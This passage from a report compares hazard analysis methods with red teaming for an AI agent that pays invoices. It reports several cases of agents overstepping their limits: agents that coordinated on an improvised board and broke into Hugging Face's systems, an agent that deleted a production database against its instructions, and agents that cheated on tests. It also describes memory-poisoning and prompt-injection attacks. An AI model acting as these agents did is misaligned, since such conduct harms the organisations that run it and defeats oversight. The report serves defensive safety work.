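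Scores are harder to check. A model has no data on how often fraudsters write to the company, but it will still give an occurrence score if asked. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of the field, lists inconsistent scores among the weaknesses of language models. The team should leave the occurrence column empty in the model's draft and fill it in from its own records and test runs.

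The length of a model's list is a poor guide to its quality. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* compared five models' analyses of the same three systems, including a medical pump and a car's emergency brake. One model produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and another produced 183. At three minutes each, reviewing 183 entries would take more than nine hours, and by the end reviewers might be approving them without thinking. The 1,159 hazards that Hong and colleagues generated for a hiking chatbot would take about 58 hours to review at the same rate.

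A model can also leave gaps in the analysis. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* prevents one kind of gap by creating an empty slot for each control action under each of STPA's four headings. The model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. The invoice team can do the same with an empty table. This ensures that every question gets an answer, but it doesn't check whether the answers are right.

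The hardest fault to notice is a blind spot that the model writing the table shares with the model running the task. If the agent treats any polite email from a supplier's usual contact as a valid request, the same model might not flag the words "on request" in the specification when it writes the table. None of these studies tested this directly, but *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a medical study, offers some indirect evidence. Language models and experts listed the limitations of published research on microbes and cancer. The models tended to list the same limitations as one another, while the experts listed different, complementary ones. The models included ones from Google and OpenAI, so using another provider's model for the analysis may help less than asking another person.

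If the team pastes real supplier emails into its prompt as context, an instruction hidden in one of them by an attacker could steer the model's analysis. The team should use invented examples instead, which also keeps suppliers' bank details private.

### People first, then the model

A sensible working order is for people to write first, the model to add to their list, and people to strike out what doesn't belong:

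1. The team holds its premortem and fills in a first version of the failure table without a model.
2. The model receives the specification and the table, and suggests up to five missing failure modes for each step.
3. The people who know each step strike out irrelevant suggestions and give a short reason for each.
4. The team scores the remaining rows and marks which ones came from the model.

For the invoice agent, this limits the model to 30 suggestions, which the team could review in an hour and a half at three minutes each. The reasons in step 3 make it harder to delete a serious failure just because the list is tedious.

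The evidence covers only parts of this order. Qi and colleagues found that expert review improved the results, but they studied two technical systems, using an early version of ChatGPT and people who knew STPA. Their study also gives some support for having a model add to a human list, because ChatGPT produced unsafe control actions that were missing from the published analyses. But ChatGPT wrote first in all three of their arrangements, so they didn't test whether people should start, and they didn't test a limit on the number of suggestions.

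Having people write first serves the same purpose as starting a premortem in silence. A long, confidently worded list from a model could influence them as much as a colleague who speaks first. The clerk may read 60 tidy rows, assume that they cover everything, and never mention the supplier she always phones. The model can't add that row, because nobody has written the habit down.

Before showing the model its table, the team can run a small test of its own by giving the model only the specification, in a separate session, and asking for the ten most serious failures. It can then check whether the list includes the forged bank details and the three payments for shelving. If the model misses both, the team has a good reason not to rely on it for the next workflow. If it finds both, that is encouraging, but there may still be failures that both the model and the team missed.

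## How well people without safety training do this work

The analysis depends on the clerk, the buyer, the accountant and the finance manager, even if a model helps, and none of them has done one before. The methods suit this team if it can finish the analysis, if another team would find much the same failures, if those failures are real, and if the company changes something as a result. Researchers have studied hospital staff, engineering students and people who build AI products, but none of the studies below involved a business team analysing an agent. Hospital staff are the closest match, because they know a process from daily work and are often new to the method.

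### Finding the time to finish

In 2024, a children's department at a Finnish university hospital tried FMEA for six months. Until then it had analysed incidents only after they happened. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff proposed 19 topics and teams completed eight analyses. Finding time was a bigger obstacle than using the method. Seven analyses never took place because participants had no time. In three other cases the person in charge saw no need for an analysis, and one unit was interested but couldn't think of a suitable process.

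The eight teams had three to six members and each needed between two and four hours. Four of them analysed something new, such as the replacement of the electronic patient records in intensive care, so their position was similar to the invoice team's. Together, the eight teams found 59 failure modes in 24 hours of meetings, or one every 24 minutes. The meetings included learning the method, scoring and planning remedies. At that rate, the invoice team would need about 20 hours for a table of 50 rows.

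Other hospitals set aside more time. *A practical guide to Failure Mode and Effects Analysis in health care* (Ashley, Armitage and Neary, 2010) recommends 10 to 15 hours for a team's first FMEA, even on a narrow topic, spread over four to six meetings. *Where are my instruments?* describes FMEAs of the delivery of borrowed surgical instruments at two Dutch hospitals. At each hospital, eight team members and two facilitators met six times for about two hours. That is about 120 person-hours per hospital, compared with about 12 for a typical Finnish team.

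### The Stuttgart experiment

STPA has a reputation for being hard to learn. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared it with FMEA and fault trees in a study of 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. The students worked in three groups of seven on the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision warnings. Each group used every method once, each time on a different system, so no method was tested only on the easy systems.

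The students had little experience with safety analysis. They attended a one-hour lecture and then two hours of training on each method, mostly practical exercises. For each analysis, they had two hours to list safety requirements, which are things the software must do or avoid.

| Method | Average share of all requirements listed | Average share of the types of requirement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
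| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA took longest but produced more requirements per minute than the other methods. The STPA groups used almost all of their two hours, so they might have found more requirements with extra time. The students considered FMEA the easiest to learn, but they rated STPA as more applicable to software. The differences in overall ease of use were not statistically significant.

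The experiment shows that beginners can produce an STPA after a few hours of training, but it is weaker evidence that STPA finds more real hazards. There were only three analyses per method. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also compared each list with everything the groups had written down, so a hazard that every group missed didn't count against any of them. The three shares in the second column add up to 100%, which suggests that a requirement was counted once for each method that found it. If so, the column mostly measures how long each method's list was. The types of requirement came partly from a classification by Leveson, which may have favoured STPA, her own method.

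The students had also worked with software built into machines, so they probably found control diagrams easier than an accountant would. Mylius estimates that a safety engineer needs a few weeks to learn STPA. That is consistent with the experiment, because producing a first list takes less skill than producing one that others can rely on.

### What people in AI companies expect

Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, interviewed eight people who develop complex systems, advise companies on them or teach the subject. One had invented a hazard analysis method and tried it at a company, which liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for its schedule. A consultant had a client that struggled to train its staff in STPA. Formal analysis was mainly done in regulated industries, and teams tended to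 record hazards in spreadsheets that somebody had to update by hand.

One team usually left its designer out of these discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title". If the invoice team left out its clerk for the same reason, the discussions would lack the person who knows which suppliers need a phone call.

These interviews were preliminary, and people were reluctant to take part. Martelaro and colleagues approached 37 people to recruit eight, and two asked to see the questions first. The researchers suspect that people worry about liability if they discuss the risks they know of.

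In a larger study, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies who assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer explained FMEA and STPA in about five minutes each, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then asked for first impressions of each method.

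Participants liked the structure of both methods. Many already knew something similar to FMEA, but parts of STPA were unfamiliar to them. They wanted concrete evidence that STPA works before trying it, and simple processes that people with different backgrounds could follow. Some pointed out that FMEA, unlike STPA, has no systematic way to consider how people interact with a system.

Nobody in this study carried out an analysis, so the participants' opinions help predict which method colleagues will agree to try more than how well they will do it. The Stuttgart students, who had used both methods, did not find STPA significantly harder than FMEA. A company could therefore start with FMEA, which people accept more readily, and introduce STPA once they have seen a problem that the FMEA table missed, such as the three payments for shelving.

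### Would another team find the same failures?

The two British hospital teams in the study by Shebl and colleagues separately analysed the same process, the use of two antibiotics. Both divided it into the same main steps. But they did not reach similar conclusions about what could fail or how severe the failures would be, according to AHRQ PSNet, a patient safety website run by a US government agency.

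Some of this disagreement may be legitimate, because the teams came from two hospitals that may work somewhat differently. Two teams are also too few to show how much FMEAs usually differ. Still, a finished table may depend on who took part, so it helps to know who they were when judging it.

Ashley and Armitage (2010) found in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis: an empirical analysis of failure mode scoring procedures* that scores also varied considerably between members of the same team, and that the ranking of failures could depend on how the team arrived at a joint score. They suggest discussing each score until everyone agrees, so that people hear one another's reasons. The Finnish teams did this but skipped individual scores, so a quiet member could go along with the others without anyone noticing. It would be better for people to write down their own scores before the discussion. If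 the clerk gives forged emails an occurrence score of 5 and the finance manager gives them a 2, the clerk may have caught some that the manager never heard about.

A company can also make use of disagreement between teams. *Risk assessment of failure during transitioning from in-centre to home haemodialysis* describes a joint project between hospitals in Singapore and London on moving kidney patients to dialysis at home. One hospital had decades of experience with this and the other was still planning its programme. The two hospitals did the FMEA independently and then adjusted it together.

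The invoice team could try this on a small scale by splitting into two groups of three, who list failures for step 4 separately. The overlap between the lists then gives a rough idea of how many failures both groups missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some fish and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch:

Estimated total = (failures found by group A × failures found by group B) ÷ failures found by both

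Suppose one group finds 12 failures, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. The groups have found 16 different failures between them, so about four are still missing. If only three were on both lists, the estimated total would be 40, and the groups would have found fewer than half.

The formula assumes that the groups work independently and that every failure is equally easy to find. Colleagues tend to think of the same obvious failures and miss the same less obvious ones, so the true number of failures is probably higher than the estimate. A small overlap between the groups' lists is a good reason to continue the analysis, but a large overlap doesn't prove that the combined list is complete.

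### Are the failures real, and do people miss important ones?

Shebl and colleagues checked how well the hospital teams understood their own process. A researcher followed pharmacists on their ward visits for two weeks, watched nurses prepare and give the antibiotics, and spent two days in the laboratories. The main steps she identified matched those of both teams, and the teams' descriptions were more detailed than hers. This is good evidence that people who do a job can describe it accurately.

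The teams were less successful at listing everything that could go wrong. The researchers sent the results to 56 colleagues who had been invited to join the teams but hadn't taken part. Only three replied with comments. One, a senior doctor, named important failures that the teams had missed, such as not checking for allergies and not recording the patient's weight and age. Both teams also overlooked missed doses, even though these were the most common type in the hospitals' incident reports.

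A missed dose may be easy to overlook because a process description lists actions, and a missed dose is the absence of one. The invoice team can guard against this by asking at every step what would happen if the agent didn't do it. STPA and the military checklist both include this question.

A tool can also train people to think of more problems. *FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) tested a program for people who build AI applications by writing prompts. The program, Farsight, reads the prompt and shows news about related incidents, and a language model suggests possible uses, affected people and harms. The participants were 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. Each person spent up to ten minutes listing the possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then used one of three aids on a different application, and afterwards listed the harms of an article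 summariser, again without help.

| Aid used in between | Average change in the number of harms listed without help |
|---|---|
| Farsight | 2.42 more |
| A shorter version of Farsight | 3.00 more |
| A written guide with questions and a list of harm types | 0.14 fewer |

The average likelihood and severity of the harms did not change significantly. If the additional harms are as serious as the earlier ones, the longer list contains a greater number of serious harms, but the ratings are too unreliable to settle this. Three raters scored each harm, and their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, barely better than chance. For one suggested harm, that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation, the likelihood scores ranged from 1 to 4 on a four-point scale. Four of the seven raters had also worked on the paper. Participants wrote the second list straight after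 the exercise, so it is unknown how long the improvement lasts.

Before using Farsight, most participants began with how the application might break. Afterward, more of them began with who would use it and for what, and considered people affected only indirectly. For the invoice agent, the first approach leads to "the agent misreads the amount", and the second to "a small supplier can't pay its staff because our payment is late". A team needs both kinds of finding, and the first step of STPA helps find the second.

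### What happens after the analysis

The Finnish teams planned 52 remedies for their 59 failure modes. Some were simple, such as phoning patients before their first appointment at a new location. Others required new equipment or training. Färlin‐Helin and colleagues do not report whether anyone carried them out, and they note that FMEA studies usually recommend remedies but seldom show that failures became rarer. Teams don't always carry out the remedies they think of. The video game teams, for example, thought of remedies in their premortems but rarely simplified their games.

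The best information on agents comes from *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 35 IBM developers from different product teams who had all tried to reduce the risks of an agent. Each developer ranked five risks, then diagrammed one of them, with its causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and the measures against both. They did this during a one-hour interview that also covered other questions, which suggests that developers can produce a simple analysis quickly if someone guides them. The researchers didn't assess how complete the diagrams were.

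The developers most often worried about inaccurate results (19 of 35), actions that nobody could explain or trace (16), and leaks of confidential or personal information (14). They were less aware of harms further from the product, such as people losing their jobs. Nine said that agents were too new for their organisation to have established practices, so they relied on their own judgment.

Developers mainly ranked risks by the consequences for the business, such as whether the agent would do its task, whether users would trust it, and whether the company would break a regulation. This helps with failures that cost the company money, but a late payment to a small supplier could end up at the bottom of the list. Surprisingly, developers also tended to give higher priority to risks that nobody fully understood how to fix. That is sensible for planning research, but a team with a launch date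 should also make the easy fixes, since removing an unnecessary permission may take only a few minutes.

Many known risks remained because reducing them had drawbacks or was somebody else's job. Twenty-two developers mentioned the engineering work required, and 12 said restrictions made the agent less useful or less accurate. Fifteen said some risks came from other teams' components or were outside their responsibility. One product depended on a tool with a security weakness, but the team that owned the tool said fixing it was not a priority. A team should therefore check that each owner named in its failure table has agreed to make the change.

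These developers had experience with reducing risks, so an average team may do less of it. They all worked for IBM, and Lee and colleagues relied on the developers' own accounts of their work. But cost and unclear responsibility are problems outside IBM too, and a finance team that depends on its IT department for every change is likely to have them.

### Who should do the analysis

The strongest argument for letting business staff do the analysis is that they know the process and its exceptions. The hospital teams described their work in more detail than a researcher who had watched it for two weeks. An outside safety engineer would have to learn the invoice process from the clerk anyway.

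However, people without safety training may miss technical causes. A clerk can easily see that paying an invoice twice is bad, but she is unlikely to guess that two copies of the agent could overwrite each other's running total. Even engineers find this difficult. People interviewed by Martelaro and colleagues had trouble dividing machine-learning systems into parts and locating the source of a problem. At IBM, the cybersecurity team raised the alarm about an agent that was trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, which contains all its other files.

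A team with both business and technical staff can divide the columns of the failure table between them. Either group alone would miss failures, though not the same ones. The clerk, the buyer and the accountant know most about the failure modes, their effects on the business and how anyone would notice them. The person who set up the permissions should check the causes and the existing controls, ideally with a security specialist for steps that involve money or outside email.

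A harder problem is that the people doing the analysis may want a particular result. Participants in the 2022 interviews by Rismani and colleagues said that product teams earn recognition for launching products, so work that delays a launch is unwelcome. In Finland, the person in charge of a unit or process decided whether anyone would analyse it, and three declined without anyone checking whether they were right.

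Business staff can also have a reason to exaggerate the risks. If the agent will take over most of a clerk's work, she may hope the analysis stops the company from deploying it. The company should tell her what will happen to her job before it asks her what could go wrong. It should also judge each failure by whether a tester can reproduce it, whatever the motives of the person who suggested it.

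Companies can also pay people for warnings. Martelaro and colleagues heard about one company that paid employees a bonus if a failure they had warned about later occurred. This encourages people to report problems, but it pays nothing if the company acts on the warning and prevents the failure. Paying the bonus once the company has confirmed and fixed the weakness would avoid this.

### Training, a facilitator and enough time

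None of these studies compared teams with and without a facilitator, or tested how much training is enough, but they do describe the help available to the teams that finished. In Finland, one of the researchers led every meeting, explained the method, asked questions from different points of view and wrote down the results. She worked in the department and knew its processes. The Dutch teams had two facilitators each. The Stuttgart groups chose a moderator and a note-taker from their own members, but they had step-by-step instructions and a complete worked example.

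A finance team needs someone who has practised the method and isn't responsible for the launch date. An internal auditor could do this, and the team probably doesn't need a safety engineer in every meeting. The arrangement below is an untested starting point based on these studies.

| Need | What the studies support | What the invoice team could do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Two hours on each method, mostly practice, after a one-hour introduction | Practise FMEA on a familiar task, such as approving travel expenses, before starting on the agent |
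| Facilitator | Someone who explains the method, asks questions and writes down the results | Ask an internal auditor to lead the meetings and the person who set up the permissions to attend all of them |
| Time for FMEA | Two to four hours for about seven failure modes; 10 to 15 hours for a thorough first analysis | Hold five meetings of two and a half hours, starting with steps 4 to 6 |
| Time for STPA | About two hours for students who already knew similar systems | Use the half-day version for steps 4 to 6, after separate training |
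| Outside check | One outside reader found important failures that two teams had missed | Ask someone from another department, in person, to name three missing failures |

The outside check should happen in person because almost nobody in the hospital study answered the emails. The outside reviewer should also see the specification before the failure table, so that the team's list doesn't limit which failures the reviewer thinks of.

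Five FMEA meetings with six people take 75 hours, which at 40 euros an hour costs 3,000 euros. That is far less than the 50,000 euros that one successful forged email might cost. But the meetings are certain to take up the time of people who are already busy, while the fraud may never happen. The company should therefore schedule the meetings before it sets a launch date, and move the launch if they don't take place.

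## What hazard analysis and red teaming each find

The invoice team could skip its analysis meetings, build the agent, and pay specialists to attack it. The main reason to do the analysis first is the claim that people working from a description catch failures that red teamers miss. No published experiment seems to test this on agents, for example by giving one group the specification and another the working system, then comparing the failures they list. Indirect evidence suggests that analysis finds some failures earlier, but it is much less clear that red teamers would never have found them.

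### A list of failures after a year of attacks

Microsoft has come closest to running such an experiment, though not on purpose. In April 2025, Bryan, Severi and colleagues described *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, their list of 27 ways agents can fail, as a failure mode and effects analysis. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI products, led the work and then spent 12 months attacking agents already in use. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, from June 2026, reports that these attacks confirmed some predictions and disproved others. It adds seven categories but doesn't name the disproved predictions, so readers can't work out how often the first list was right.

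The first list also came partly from testing. Microsoft began with failures found in its own earlier red teaming, and Bryan and colleagues also tried to make systems fail, reviewed code and interviewed outside developers. The comparison therefore can't cleanly separate analysis from red teaming, but it does show what a broad early analysis by specialists left out.

| New category | What goes wrong | Why the 2025 list lacked it |
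|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | The agent relies on an outside component that somebody has tampered with | Mostly new technology, though the list had compromised tools |
| Abuse of plugins and tool connections | The agent trusts a connected tool more than it should | The common standard for such connections wasn't yet widespread |
| Visual attacks | Something on the screen misleads an agent that operates a computer | Such agents were still mainly in research |
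| Goal hijacking | The agent pursues another goal while seeming to do its task | A finer distinction within a category on the list |
| Trust escalation between agents | One agent claims authority it doesn't have, and another believes it | A finer distinction; the list had agents that impersonate others |
| Contaminated session | Something the agent reads early distorts its later decisions | Missed |
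| Disclosure of capabilities | The agent reveals how it works, which helps an attacker | Missed |

The last column is an interpretation, since Microsoft doesn't sort the categories this way. On this reading, three of the seven depend largely on technology that spread after the first list was published. For example, researchers published 99 security weaknesses in software for the Model Context Protocol in 2025. But Bryan and colleagues had set out to cover future agents as well as existing ones, so excusing all three omissions because of timing would be too generous.

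The two clear misses were leaked instructions and contaminated sessions. Leaking a chatbot's instructions is mostly embarrassing, but leaking an agent's instructions shows an attacker which tools it has and when it asks for approval. A contaminated session is hard to spot in a list of steps because no single step looks wrong. The invoice team could miss the first problem by relying on its experience with a chatbot, and the second by working through its table strictly one row at a time.

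Red teamers got past human approval more consistently than they exploited any other weakness, and the 2025 list included this failure. It described an approver who receives so many requests that he stops reading them, much as the finance manager did in the premortem. Prompt injection and false entries in an agent's memory were also frequent, and both were on the list.

Some of the successful attacks used small steps that did not clearly need review individually, although their combined result did. The three payments for shelving had the same structure. Red teamers can therefore find failures that build up over several steps, at least when an attacker causes them. This weakens the argument that only a method like STPA will reveal them.

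In another experiment, Bryan and colleagues planted a false instruction in the memory of an email assistant, telling it to forward certain internal messages to an outsider. The assistant, which ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, complied for four of ten relevant emails. In the other six cases it hadn't checked its memory. When the researchers changed the prompt so that the assistant checked its memory before every reply, the share rose to more than 80%. An analyst could have listed this failure without running a test, but would probably not have guessed that checking memory more consistently would make it twice as common.

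Specialists with years of experience in attacking AI wrote the 2025 list. A finance team shouldn't expect to match it, but can use it as a source of questions.

### Failures without an attacker

All seven new categories concern attackers. The 2025 list also had 11 safety failures, such as unfair treatment of some users, most of which can happen without an attacker. A year of red teaming added no new safety failures, probably because red teamers look mainly for attacks, so this is poor evidence that the list of safety failures was complete.

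One of the 11 is the loss of knowledge inside an organisation. Bryan and colleagues imagine a company that leaves its bookkeeping to an agent. The agent's provider goes out of business, and nobody at the company remembers how to produce the accounts. A tester can't reproduce this in a short test because it takes years to develop. Participants in a premortem set far enough in the future could raise it, particularly if the clerk takes part.

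Red teaming can also test for failures that involve no attacker. Reid and colleagues say red teamers can create conditions such as ambiguous instructions, agents with contradictory goals, and shortages of time or resources. For example, a tester could submit three legitimate invoices for one order and discover that the finance manager never sees them. But the tester would first have to think of that case, and the control diagram helps them do so.

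Hazard analysis can find failures that give a tester nothing to attack, such as a decision that nobody has been assigned to make. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies STPA and two related methods to a coding agent at a typical AI company, using published safety policies and other public documents. The documents describe four kinds of decision, including pausing the agent and reporting incidents, without naming anyone to make them. They name someone who may widen the agent's use, but no one who may narrow it. Companies may have assigned these decisions without disclosing it, and the researchers did not test their findings. They also contrast their methods with tests of a model, not with red teaming of a whole workflow.

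The invoice team can ask the same question about its own documents in a few minutes. If the finance manager can raise the agent's payment limit, someone should also have the authority to lower it and know that doing so is their job.

### Finding a design mistake sooner

In its announcement of RAMPART and Clarity, Microsoft argues the opposite of its own red-team report, writing that the most expensive safety failures "almost always trace back to design mistakes that nobody questioned early enough". A typical mistake is to give an agent a tool without working out what could go wrong. The announcement contains no figures and promotes a product for questioning designs early.

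According to Microsoft, red teamers do find these failures, but so late that fixing them costs more. If the statement is right, it supports doing the analysis early to save money, but it doesn't show that red teamers miss these failures.

*STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025), published by Google, gives a clearer example: a system that shows road closures on Google Maps. (Theo Klein is a Google engineer, not the psychologist who described the premortem.) An outside organisation regularly sends a full list of closed roads. The software compares each list with the previous one and passes on only the differences. If the instruction to close 25th Street gets lost, the map shows the street as open. The next list still includes 25th Street, but so did the previous one, so the software finds no difference and never resends the instruction.

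Every part works as its designers intended, so ordinary tests would show nothing wrong as long as every instruction arrived. A tester would have found the mistake by deliberately dropping one instruction and then looking at the map, but someone had to think of doing that. The engineers found the mistake with STPA, in 26 hours of work, and fixed it before it caused an incident. They estimate that a fix after launch would have taken months.

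The invoice agent could have the same fault. If it reads only new emails, and the accounting system fails just after it has opened one, it might never return to that email's invoice, and the supplier would be the first to notice.

### Google's outages in hindsight

Mylius cites a count of at least four preventable incidents from Google's trial of STPA. The count comes from *STPA at Google* (Falzone and Thomas, 2021). Google's later accounts give examples, not a count. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024) explains one outage in detail, which may or may not be among the four.

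Google has software that monitors how much computing capacity each internal service uses and reduces the service's allowance if it regularly uses less than that allowance. In 2021, the software received a usage figure that was far too low for one important service. It calculated a smaller allowance but, as a precaution, waited several weeks before applying it so that somebody could object. Nobody objected because no one received a message about the pending change. When the software applied the smaller allowance, the service ran short of capacity and a major outage followed.

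A control diagram shows that this outage had two causes, wrong feedback to the software and missing feedback to the engineers. Engineers had paid a lot of attention to how the software calculated allowances and much less to where its figures came from. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that several other outages there also involved missing or wrong feedback to people. The proposed three-day wait before the invoice company's first payment to a new account also depends on feedback, and would be useless if nobody received a notice during those days.

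The explanation is convincing, but a missing arrow is much easier to notice once engineers know from an outage where to look. Google's analyses have also produced hundreds of scenarios, and a list that long is bound to include some that resemble past incidents. Preventing an incident also depends on choosing the right scenario to fix. If an analysis produced 300 scenarios, four of which later came true, and the company fixed 30 at random, it would prevent less than half an incident on average, though good engineers would choose better than that.

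Klein and colleagues add that, for past incidents, STPA found issues beyond those Google already knew about. This suggests that STPA can reveal more than an ordinary investigation, though they give no figures. None of these accounts compares STPA with red teaming.

A fairer test would give analysts only the documents from before an incident and count their false leads as well as the failures they correctly predicted. The hospital study by Shebl and colleagues came close to this. The incident reports contained the missed doses that both teams had overlooked, while the teams listed many failures that never appeared in the reports, perhaps because they were rare or nobody reported them.

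The invoice company could run a small test before it trusts its failure table for the agent. Someone who doesn't know last year's mistakes could fill in a table for the clerk's current process, and the accountant could then compare it with the records. If the table omits the most common mistake, the team should expect similar gaps in the agent's table.

### Attempts and opportunities

For an agent to overstep its limits, it has to try, and the system has to let it. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, expresses this as a formula for each attempt at a task:

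e = a × b

Here e is the chance that the agent does something outside its limits, a is the chance that it tries, and b is the chance that an attempt succeeds. A team can learn a good deal about b by reading the list of permissions, but it has to run the agent to learn a. The two probabilities aren't fully independent, because an agent may try different things after the system blocks it.

Two experiments that Bouke cites show why a tester should record both attempted and successful forbidden actions. In one, agents tried a forbidden action in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. In the other, they tried in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three. The agents in the second experiment tried at least as often, and a single wider permission could turn most of their attempts into losses, but measuring only the harm done would make their system look much safer. Of the 102 published agent evaluations that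 Bouke audited, 79 did not separate blocked attempts from successful ones, or did not mention doing so.

Tests can also end too soon. An agent that can't finish its task may keep trying. If it has a 1% chance of overstepping on each attempt and never gives up, the chance that it oversteps within K attempts is 1 − 0.99ᴷ. This is about 10% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred, so a test that ends after ten would usually find no overstepping. If the agent also has a 9% chance on each attempt of stopping to ask a clerk, the chance that it ever oversteps is only 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%, even with no limit on attempts.

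Anyone who reads the task specification can check whether the agent has a way to stop, such as handing the task to a person. In one set of tests that Bouke cites, an agent could pass only by cheating. Giving GPT-5, now an old model, the option of handing the task to a person reduced its cheating rate from 54% to 9%.

Bouke also examined 22 incidents that became public between January 2025 and September 2026. In 20 of them, the agent's surroundings allowed it to have an effect outside its limits. This is only limited support for checking permissions on paper, because the count partly reflects how Bouke selected the incidents. Bouke included an event only if an agent had such an effect or tried to, and companies tend to report the attempts that succeeded. The other two incidents were experiments that researchers had designed to stay inside a closed test environment.

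A more informative figure from the audit favours testing. In 19 of the 22 incidents, the agent had open internet access from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. An analyst who read the description of such an environment would have written "no internet access" and missed the fault, because the plan was sound but the system didn't match it. A team can use analysis to identify the limits it depends on, but it still has to test each one on the real system.

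Only one of the 22 incidents involved an agent in ordinary use. In July 2025, an agent with permission to delete a live production database did so against its instructions. Three months earlier, Bryan and colleagues had described an agent that deletes all the entries in a database to make room for new ones. The two agents had different reasons for deleting data, but a single table row on misuse of the permission to delete would cover both.

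### One incident, row by row

The largest incident in the audit took place at OpenAI in May 2026, during a test with 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. The agents set up a message board that nobody had planned, and about 1,200 of them used it. About 700 took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

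| What went wrong | Where an analysis could show it | Would a team have found it without hindsight? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents kept going on tasks they couldn't solve | A table row for "fails to stop" | Probably, because the 1980 military checklist asks about it |
| Agents could reach the internet | A table row for the worst use of each permission | Only if somebody checked the real settings |
| Agents could use an exposed credential | Nowhere in a specification, since nobody meant to expose it | Unlikely; a search of the built system would be better |
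| Agents coordinated through a message board | An extra arrow between agents in the control diagram | Unlikely, because the diagram shows the channels that people designed |

The answers in the last column are guesses with the same weakness as Google's retrospective analysis. The first guess is the safest because its question comes from a list written decades before the incident. The invoice team would ask that question about an invoice that matches no order.

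STPA can miss communication channels that nobody planned, such as the message board. Seven of the 22 incidents involved several agents, and in all seven the agents communicated through something that nobody had provided for that purpose, such as a public wiki or a file-hosting site. A team can catch more of these channels by adding an arrow to the diagram wherever one agent can write something that another can read. For example, two copies of the invoice agent could leave each other notes in the comments field of a supplier's record. The team won't think of every such place, so it would still need to watch the running system.

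OpenAI's report also describes a smaller event on 8 May that served as a warning. An agent couldn't reach the material it needed and looked for another way. One route failed, but the agent wrote to a place it wasn't supposed to use. A company that adds a row to its FMEA table after every near miss would have recorded this one, though perhaps too late to help.

An arrow on a control diagram is weak evidence that the control works. In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon a task using the command provided for that. The command was misconfigured and didn't work, and the model tried to give up seven more times. The fault wouldn't have appeared on a control diagram, but one test run would have exposed it.

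### Which method for which failure

In the table below, "measured" means somebody counted or compared the method's findings, and "argued" means the entry rests on reasoning or selected examples. No entry comes from a direct comparison of hazard analysis with red teaming on the same agent.

| Type of failure | Method likelier to find it | Measured or argued | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permission that the task doesn't need | FMEA, with a row for each permission | Argued | The team can read it from the specification |
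| Missing feedback between parts that work | STPA | Argued | Google's road closures and its 2021 outage |
| Honest actions that add up to harm | STPA | Argued | The three payments for shelving |
| A decision that nobody is responsible for | STPA | Argued | Gaps in AI companies' published policies |
| Slow harm, such as lost knowledge among staff | Premortem | Argued | Testers can't wait for it |
| A severe problem in a plan, before anything exists | Premortem, compared with brainstorming | Measured | The torpedo experiment, with about 20 teams |
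| Common everyday omissions | Records of past incidents, compared with FMEA | Measured | Missed doses at two hospitals |
| How often an agent obeys a planted instruction | Red teaming | Measured | Four in ten emails, then more than 80% |
| Human approval that an attacker can get past | Red teaming | Measured, but without published counts | Microsoft's year of attacks |
| A limit that exists only on paper | Red teaming, or a direct test of the limit | Argued | 19 incidents with unintended internet access |
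| A stop command that doesn't work | A direct test of the command | Argued | One incident with Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Channels that agents improvise | Monitoring of the running system | Argued | Seven incidents with several agents |
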